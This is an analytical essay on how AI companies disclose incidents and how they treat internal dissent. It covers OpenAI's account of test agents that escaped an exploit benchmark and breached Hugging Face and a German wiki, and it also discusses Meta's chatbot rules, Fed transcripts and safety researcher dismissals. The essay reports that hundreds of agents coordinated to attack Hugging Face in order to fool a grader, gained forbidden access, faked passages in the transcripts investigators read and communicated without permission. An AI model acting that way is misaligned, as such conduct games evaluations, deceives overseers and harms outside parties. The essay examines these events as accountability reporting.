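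The report's main admission is cautious: "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that they "should have", which accepts that staff ought to have acted, not only that an earlier response was possible. News reports that day, such as Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), quoted "could". The difference is one of tone, and because both texts are public, it misled nobody who read them together. Perhaps the lawyers checked the report more carefully because state investigators were more likely to read it.

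Most reporters also blurred the distinction between seeing that agents had gained forbidden access and understanding how. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI said only that a team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden access. It did not say that the team understood how the agents had gained that access, or that an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

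Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, where he reads the report as showing that staff repeatedly saw the message board and "decided not to interfere", halt work or tell their superiors. That reading fits 27 June, when on-call staff made a decision, but for late May OpenAI disclosed only an observation. The team may have decided to say nothing, told someone who did not pass it on, or thought the finding was harmless.

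Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI's report quotes essentially no reasoning from the models or from employees. This is true of the report, but OpenAI's blog post does quote agents debating whether their attack on Hugging Face was allowed. The objection about employees applies to both documents. Neither gives the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test go on, which would tell readers much more about the company than the agents' debate does.

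Forlini also noticed that the report omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers used to set the agents their task. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use or alter, and OpenAI did not answer her question about the prompt. The prompt would show whether anyone had told the agents which systems were off limits.

METR's report is the better guide to the agents' behaviour but says almost nothing about the people involved. The researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it, which corrects the usual explanation that the agents wanted to look up answers. OpenAI's post names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, though further down it says that many agents already had the answers and were worrying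 about how the test would be graded. Hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive a grader is more alarming than cheating by looking up answers, which is a familiar fault in AI models. Readers of OpenAI's post alone might have missed how central this deception was.

Willison thought that OpenAI's report mostly repeated the Black Hat talk, while METR's contained much that was new. OpenAI deserves some credit for that too, because it supplied the data.

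METR disclosed the limits of its investigation. Its team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully faked passages. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It had shown OpenAI more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in private but could publish only 30. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

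In an unusually frank footnote, METR's researchers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but this concern may have softened the wording.

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, written for the AI publication Transformer, Jackson and Ford (2026) complained mainly about the investigators' dependence on OpenAI. They credited OpenAI for inviting respected researchers but objected that the company had chosen the investigators, the dates and the data. The investigators never got access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's researcher on the team, said that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they received a much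 fuller set of data. To its credit, OpenAI had invited them back partly because they had complained about gaps. But if their access had ended after the first two days, the public would have got a less accurate account under METR's name.

The choice of dates matters most to whether OpenAI misled anyone. OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the late-May observation, and almost every transcript METR read dated from 7 July or later. METR's terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board. On-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the July break-in came to light, so the statement can be true only if that finding never reached those leaders, which no outsider free to publish has checked.

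Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, had a different criticism of the coverage. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that the talk of machines going rogue distracted from the real problem. In its blog post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. That may be right, but it also makes the attack sound like a milestone in AI history, when it happened partly because OpenAI had not extended its existing monitoring to these tests.

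### The employees' warning

In emails that The New York Times saw, the two employees had warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced the technology was or to secure it. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures.

OpenAI's blog post partly supports them. The company had software that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not run it on the tests behind the attack. OpenAI calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company told readers in August which safeguard had been missing, but not that two of its own people had complained about monitoring months earlier.

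This is the clearest omission in OpenAI's account of the attack. It does not contradict anything in the August report, and the leaders who ran the July response may not have known about the message board even if executives had received a general complaint about monitoring. But the report gives the impression that the problem became obvious only "with the benefit of hindsight". Readers would have judged that phrase differently if they had known about the emails.

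The evidence has gaps. The Times saw the messages but dated them only to "months before" the attack, and the reported excerpts do not show whether the employees had these particular tests in mind. Large companies also receive many warnings, and newspapers report the ones that come true. According to a summary attached to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

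It also matters who received the emails. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays employees' claim in the Times story that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many day-to-day security decisions. The employees also said Altman was not closely involved. If Brockman or Stuckey saw the warning before OpenAI published its report, the company's leadership knew about the omission. If the warning reached only executives who ran model releases, the people who wrote the report may not have known about it.

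There were earlier warnings. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Those concerns were about OpenAI's security practices in general, so they are weak evidence about what anyone foresaw in 2026.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's silence about the wiki is harder to defend. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan describes the events as closely parallel to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Some said they had been pressured to keep quiet, though OpenAI denies that its lawyers pressured them.

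If "weeks" is accurate, some staff knew about the wiki when OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. The report said that agents had also reached other companies' systems in "limited instances", which was true of that attack. In the blog post, OpenAI added that it had found "rare cases" of agents communicating without permission during training, often by leaving a note in "some external system", and gave as an example an invented web address on its own site. Whether or not this passage alluded to the wiki, a reader would have pictured a minor oddity confined to the lab rather than agents taking over a stranger's website.

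Here the public was misled, at least by omission. OpenAI had presented its investigation as thorough and its lessons as useful to the whole industry. Other companies and the victims of future incidents needed to know about the second attack on an outsider. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that by 1 October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI may have discovered most of those cases after August, which would reflect well on its later search. The dates on its internal incident records would show how many it already knew about.

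The omission may have been accidental. The people who knew about the wiki may not have been the people who wrote the report, just as the team that saw the message board in May was apparently not the team that handled the July break-in. In that case, the company still misled the public, but through poor internal communication. If executives or lawyers knew about the wiki and left it out, the charge is much more serious.

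The documents that would settle this question exist, or should: the May team's messages, the record of the June alert, the full email exchange with the two employees, and the drafts of the July statement and August report. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators may not get everything, because OpenAI says it hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers, and US courts often let companies withhold work prepared for lawyers ahead of a lawsuit. In 2020, however, a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned it anyway. Witnesses such as the researcher who was METR's technical contact, whom OpenAI has since dismissed, could fill some gaps.

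### Meta's rules for chatbots

Whether the public was misled in the Hugging Face case depends largely on what the people who spoke for the company knew. Meta, by contrast, had put its position in writing, and senior staff had approved it.

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published an article by Jeff Horwitz about an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Under one rule, it was acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed chatbots to comment on a child's attractiveness, and one permitted sample answer praised the body of an eight-year-old. The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing sexual acts to a child during role-play, or describing a child under 13 as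 sexually desirable.

The document also said that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. As a guide to what reviewers should let pass, it shows what Meta had decided to tolerate, but not that the company wanted its chatbots to flirt with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had raised, and declined to provide the updated document.

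Stone's statement contradicts the document on any ordinary reading. Meta could try to argue that "sensual" conversation fell short of "sexualising" because describing sexual acts was banned. Few parents would accept that distinction, and Stone said that such conversations should never have been allowed.

His other defence, that the passages were mistakes, deserves more thought but seems unlikely. In a document that long, a bad example can slip past reviewers who read only the parts relevant to them. But the permission for romantic talk was also a stated rule, and the separate limit for children under 13 suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line. The approvals make an accident even less likely. If several departments signed without reading the section on children, that would be a different but still worrying failure.

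Stone's answer did not deceive readers of the Reuters article, because the rules appeared beside it. Meta's more important statement came four months earlier, in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors. Meta called this use of its product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It said sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period. It also added restrictions.

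If the rules were already in force in April, that answer misled the public. It attributed the problem to testers manipulating the chatbots, but Meta's standards then accepted romantic conversation with children even without manipulation. The 0.02% figure may also have left out such conversations, since reviewers following the standards had no reason to mark them as violations. Meta would have had to publish its definition of sexual content for the public to check.

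Before August 2025, Meta also did not disclose what its chatbots could say to children, and parents had no way to find out. Companies do not normally publish instructions for content reviewers, because people who want to evade the rules would study them. However, OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so companies can choose to disclose rules of this kind.

Meta responded to the exposure within about two weeks. It said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them, and that it would limit teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters. It announced parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version.

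That month, internal emails made public in the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta showed that child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic AI companions. According to the state, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected stronger safeguards. One employee wrote that the decision not to let parents switch the chatbots off was Zuckerberg's. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said the same documents showed that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

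The emails show senior staff arguing about romantic chatbots well before Reuters had the document, which undermines the claim that these chatbots were a drafting error. The emails do not show who approved the specific rules on children. Meta and its critics are each quoting a few lines from a longer exchange, as both sides did with Brockman's diary.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The case was mainly about sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict does not cover what Meta said about its chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering Meta and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to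 gather information, without alleging that a company broke the law.

The day after the Reuters article, Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and final version of the standards and the names of the people responsible for them. The version history would show whether the rules on children were in force when Meta called the danger hypothetical. The comments and approvals attached to each draft would show whether anyone had questioned those rules and whether the people who answered the Journal in April had read them.

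## Does the risk of exposure make people inside less frank?

Senator Hawley asked Meta for every draft of its chatbot rules, and several states asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. Companies have a serious objection to such demands, which is that people may stop writing what they think if they expect a senator, a jury or a reporter to read it. An engineer who would have written that a test was unsafe might mention it over lunch instead, or say nothing, leaving no record for the next investigator to find.

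People who object that the risk of exposure makes staff less frank usually treat two fears as one. Some employees fear that outsiders will mock them, quote them out of context or use their words in a lawsuit. Others fear that their employer will punish them. A company can ease the first fear by removing names or delaying release, but not the second, because managers can already read the messages. Employees who fear punishment need clear rules about what they may say and protection against dismissal. Publicity may even help them, since a company will find it harder to quietly punish someone for a warning once outsiders know about it.

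Nobody appears to have measured the effect of either fear inside an AI company. The best measurements of the first fear's effect come from a central bank.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, brings together the Federal Reserve's governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They also typed up transcripts and kept them, though most members believed that the tapes were recorded over and no transcripts survived. Alan Greenspan, the chair, disclosed the transcripts in October 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the Fed soon decided to publish them with a five-year delay.

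Greenspan had warned Congress against publication. He said members needed to try out "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", and he feared that they would offer "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" instead if their words were published.

The episode gave economists an unusually good natural experiment. They could compare, word for word, how members talked when they expected no one to publish it with how they talked afterwards. Votes had been public all along, so the main change was that the discussion became public too.

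Greenspan usually opened the policy discussion with a proposal, and the others then said whether they agreed. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to track who voiced disagreement. Speech is a more sensitive measure of disagreement than votes. In a 2005 article on the meetings of 1989 to 1997, Meade had found that members disagreed aloud roughly 30% of the time but dissented in only about 7.5% of votes. Meade and Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after the 1993 decision, both on the interest rate and on the committee's stated leaning on its next move.

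They explained the drop by "career concerns", meaning a member's wish to look competent to outsiders. This can silence people even when readers will eventually learn who was right. Suppose the chair judges the economy correctly 80% of the time and a newer member 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the chair is right 28% of the time (0.8 × 0.35), and only the newer member is right 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.65), so when they disagree, the chair is right in about 68% of cases. A newer member who mainly wants to look right in five years' time should therefore echo the chair.

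The committee loses information when members hide their doubts. If three such members independently disagree with the chair, the chair has only a 38% chance of being right. But if all three hide their disagreement, the committee hears four people agree and doesn't learn that the chair is probably wrong.

A member can also look competent by preparing more thoroughly. Publication therefore has two opposing effects, and a count of dissents captures only one. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat set out to measure both, using software that sorts speech into topics. They published a plain summary, *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile, debate*, in 2015. The full study, published in 2018, used transcripts of 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006.

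Hansen and colleagues compared how newer members and veterans changed after 1993, because a simple before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes. In February 1994, for instance, the Fed began announcing its interest-rate changes immediately. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from a published transcript. If fear of publication affected members, newcomers should have changed more than veterans, while a change in the economy should have affected both groups similarly.

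Newcomers did change more. In the first part of the meeting, where members give their view of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. In the second part, where the committee debates what to do, they participated less and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. Members can prepare a statement about the economy in advance, but in a debate they have to improvise objections, which are the remarks most likely to look foolish in print.

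The economists estimated the net effect by measuring influence, meaning how well the topics one member raised predicted what others later discussed. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993, and the economists concluded in the 2018 study that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

That finding about the discussion doesn't establish that the committee set better interest rates. Members may also have moved their real arguments outside the recorded meetings. Other economists have modelled how a committee that must publish its meetings might argue informally beforehand and then perform agreement for the record, and they found signs of this at the Fed. If they are right, the transcripts exaggerate how much dissent members gave up and omit the conversations a historian would most want to read.

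### How far an AI lab resembles the Fed

The Fed's policy committee and the leadership of an AI lab are both small groups of experts who make consequential decisions under great uncertainty, and in both, one person carries unusual weight. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes wide and lasting disagreements among the Fed's policymakers behind a united front, and attributes that unity partly to the power of the chair. An engineer at OpenAI who doubts a release date that Altman favours faces a similar temptation to go along.

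The largest difference between the Fed and AI companies is job security. The Fed's chair can't dismiss a governor or a regional president for disagreeing, so the transcripts are good evidence about the fear of publication but almost none about the fear of punishment. Most American AI researchers work without a fixed term, and their employers can dismiss them for nearly any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid.

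The Fed also chose a fixed delay and publishes transcripts of whole meetings. AI researchers face leaks and lawsuits, which come without warning and usually expose only a few lines. In March 2026, a memo by Amodei leaked while the dispute it concerned was still going on. This kind of exposure probably makes people more cautious than the Fed's does but less likely to prepare what they say, because they can't know whether an outsider will ever read their words or will see more than one sentence. The Fed's transcripts also create little legal liability, whereas a plaintiff can use an engineer's remark against a company.

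The finding about preparation should carry over best to formal work, such as a safety committee's meetings or a risk report. If the writers know that METR will read the full text, they have a reason to check their claims, and METR's questions did lead Anthropic to correct a mistake about its own training. The finding about conformity is more relevant to Slack, where people think aloud. A lab that wanted better preparation without most of the conformity could publish its safety committee's minutes after a delay and keep chat private. But the Fed's five-year delay did not protect dissent, and five years is a very long time in AI. A shorter delay would be more useful to the public and more frightening to the speakers.

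### Google's disappearing chats

Google has spent years adapting to the risk that courts will read its employees' messages. In 2008, while antitrust officials were examining an advertising deal with Yahoo, the company warned staff to be careful about what they wrote and made its internal chat "off the record" by default.

Google later trained employees in a programme called "Communicate with Care". According to the US Justice Department, employees were taught to address emails on certain sensitive contracts to a company lawyer, label them as privileged and ask for legal advice. US law generally protects confidential requests for legal advice from discovery, but merely copying a lawyer does not make a business email privileged. The Justice Department complained in 2022 that the lawyers often did not reply, which suggested that many of the requests were not genuine. Google denied hiding evidence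 and said it had handed over millions of documents. In other guidance, Google told staff to avoid words such as "dominance" and "market share".

Three federal judges criticised these habits. In a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had let employees decide which chats to save, even though it had a duty to preserve evidence. Chats disappeared after 24 hours if the history setting was off. Donato concluded that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process". He later told the jury that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

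In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he imposed no sanctions because they would not have changed his findings on liability. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology. She wrote that its "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" and misuse of legal privilege might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need them to decide the case either.

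These rulings establish that Google lost or shielded evidence, but not that its employees became less frank. In some surviving chats, employees asked one another to turn the history off before they discussed something sensitive, so they still meant to have the conversation. That employees avoided certain words is better evidence of self-censorship, though people who avoid the word "dominance" may still tell one another plainly what they think of a competitor.

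At Google, then, it was mainly the company that feared publication, and the chief effect was to move frank conversations to places that left no record. Losing a chat matters little to the colleagues who had it, but a great deal to anyone who later needs to know why they made a decision. In AI safety, that may be another team in the same company. If the staff on call at OpenAI had discussed the alert of 27 June in self-deleting chats, the company's own investigators would have struggled to work out why the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face continued.

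A company may let chats expire when it has no legal duty to keep them. The duty to preserve evidence generally begins once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After that, the best protection is to save messages automatically rather than leave the choice to the people who wrote them. Google began doing this in February 2023 for employees whose records it had to preserve.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

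OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni raises the other fear, that an employer will punish people. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, and both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report, on 1 October 2026, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, as Sinkewicz noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). In a statement that day, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

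On 7 October, a research leader whom OpenAI has not named sent staff a memo about the dismissals. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had by then sent to OpenAI's safety committees, but wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, OpenAI replied on X, again endorsing their recommendations and saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

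The memo and the public post match closely. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because OpenAI itself gave the memo to NPR, and its author may have written it with reporters in mind. A better test is to compare OpenAI's public statements with what the researchers say the company told them in person.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
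| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | Board members and top executives knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
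| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistaken click within minutes |

OpenAI gave none of these details publicly. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, without linking them to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. The statements are compatible, but an OpenAI employee who read all of them would not know which conversations with METR could get someone fired.

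In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also answered accusations that OpenAI had not made publicly. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

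*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) gives details that emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on METR's team. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people who work in security use them routinely, and the setting doesn't show what the messages contained. It does make the researchers' denial harder to check, much as Google's deleted chats did with Google's denial.

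On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

It is still unclear from the public record whether OpenAI had good grounds. The policies in force last summer, the findings of its investigation and any surviving messages would help considerably in judging this. OpenAI may have reasons to withhold some of this material, including other employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers' privacy is a weaker reason, because they have discussed the accusations publicly and Balesni has invited the company to put any specific concerns to them in writing.

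The chilling effect does not depend on who is right. Even if all three broke a clear rule, colleagues who don't know what the rule was may avoid conversations that it allowed. Wang wrote that the message to those who remain was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Her letter is good evidence of why people might be afraid, but it is only indirect evidence that current staff feel that way, because she and her co-authors are parties to the dispute and no longer work at OpenAI.

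OpenAI's earlier history provides some evidence. In 2024 the company fired two other researchers with ties to its safety work, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish.

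Yet in July 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the public petition to slow down automated AI development, so the dismissals of 2024 evidently did not silence staff in general. But signing a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than sending an outsider a draft or telling METR that a manager's account is incomplete, and fear of dismissal could still deter staff from doing either. OpenAI could check for this by comparing how often staff used its internal reporting channels before and after October, or by letting an outsider survey them anonymously.

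The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. The researchers had a related fear that outsiders would get narrower access, which looks better founded after Apollo complained about the scope of its own assessment.

Apollo's terms provide some of the clarity the three had asked for. Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance can now talk to Apollo with less fear of breaking an unwritten rule. But neither the terms nor SB 53 helps an employee who wants to tell Apollo something without OpenAI's knowledge.

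## Does frank talk inside a lab change what the lab does?

Protecting employees who speak frankly does the public little good if their managers carry on as before. The usual argument for internal candour is that well-informed staff will catch errors, object before a decision is final and, if nobody listens, threaten to leave. All of this depends on things the company controls. Employees can't catch an error in a report they haven't read, and they won't object if they expect punishment. An objection achieves little if the person who receives it is free to ignore it.

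Frank talk corrects a mistake only if someone notices it, someone raises it and managers act, so the losses at each stage compound. Suppose 20 employees read a draft safety report that contains a serious mistake, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them notices is 88%. If only a quarter of those who notice would say so, the chance that anyone raises it falls to 40%. If managers then act only half the time, the company corrects the mistake in 20% of cases. Showing the draft to 20 more people would raise that to 32%, while having managers act every time would raise it to 40%.

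Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that managers take complaints more seriously when the people complaining could plausibly leave, and AI researchers usually can. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who did. The board gave way within days. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of mass departures had ended the attempt to remove Altman.

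Staff can overturn even a board's largest decisions, as OpenAI's employees did after the board removed Sam Altman. But the directors had justified his removal by his lack of candour, and many employees stood to profit from a share sale that it had put in doubt. Pressure from staff makes a lab safer only when the staff want safety. Hirschman saw that leaving can weaken the complaints of those who stay, because the people who care most often go first. Jan Leike, for example, quit OpenAI over safety in 2024 and signed a petition in 2026 as an employee of Anthropic.

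### What the rules promise employees

Anthropic has had written rules on sharing safety findings with staff since October 2024, when it issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to summarize its reports on each model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards for staff with ordinary clearance, leaving out highly sensitive details. A smaller group would get minimally redacted reports so that they could point out technical problems.

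The same version let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Staff could report concerns about that officer's conduct to members of the board. Anthropic promised to investigate reports, protect those who made them from retaliation, and keep the board informed of substantial cases and overall trends.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced separate reports with a single risk report. Anthropic publishes it with redactions every few months, so any employee can compare the public text with what they know. But the new version also dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. An engineer who thinks Anthropic is moving ahead without adequate safeguards may now have no breach to report, which makes the channel for reporting breaches less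 useful.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers catastrophic risks. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, and management decides. Employees may ask for a redacted summary of the results and the recommendation, but they have to know that there is something to ask about. Anthropic's 2024 rules instead had the company send such summaries to employees.

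OpenAI directs staff who suspect a breach of the framework to its Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit contracts. They can report it to a manager, the legal or human resources department, or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promises not to retaliate and confirms that employees may contact government agencies. The policy evidently left unclear how staff may talk to outside evaluators, since after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they were still asking for clear rules on this.

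Both companies promise to investigate possible breaches and correct those they confirm. But they decide for themselves what counts as a breach and how much correction it needs.

California's SB 53 puts some pressure on the largest developers to respond to employees' concerns. They must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to an employee who reports a concern through the company's anonymous channel. They must also share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. Executives can still reject a concern, but they will find it harder to claim they never heard about it.

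No representative survey appears to show how many lab employees know about these channels or trust them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy doesn't show whether anyone uses it, so the companies could help by reporting each year how many concerns they received, how many they confirmed and how long they took to reply.

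### Greg Brockman's super PAC pledge

The best-documented case of staff pressure at an AI company involves Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Its targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

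OpenAI tried to keep its president's political donations separate from its own position. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a group campaigning for more AI regulation. Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would not make similar donations, though employees could support whom they liked. He told CNN the same thing, explaining that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, as Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. That month Leading the Future told The New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March.

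Some employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. At a meeting in May, staff pressed Lehane about the company's relationship with the super PAC. Brockman said in an interview that month that he did not agree with all of its spending decisions.

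Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview on 1 June of a public post about Brockman's support for Leading the Future. In the post, OpenAI wrote that this support was personal and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and asked people to judge its policy views by what it said and did publicly.

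Ten days later Brockman went further, telling staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

He did not announce this publicly. People who had read in February that a second $25 million was coming did not learn otherwise until 30 September, when The New York Times reported the Slack message. No one has shown OpenAI's June post to be inaccurate, but a reader who followed its advice to judge the company by its public words would have missed the change for more than three months.

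Accounts differ on how much the staff influenced Brockman's decision. The headline of Lovely's article says that employees "forced" him to back down. Stan notes that the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. The Alliance had an interest in this account, because a group of OpenAI employees had said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the super PAC.

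The best evidence for the employees' influence is Brockman's message, in which he mentions the effect on colleagues immediately before the decision. The timing also fits, since the May meeting, the post and the message came within weeks of one another. But the second payment was already overdue when staff questioned Lehane in May. Brockman may have had his own doubts, or may have been responding to earlier staff complaints or press criticism. He was also a central witness in Musk's lawsuit that spring, which gave him another reason to avoid bad publicity. The staff probably helped turn a late payment into a cancelled one, but the published messages don't establish that they forced the cancellation.

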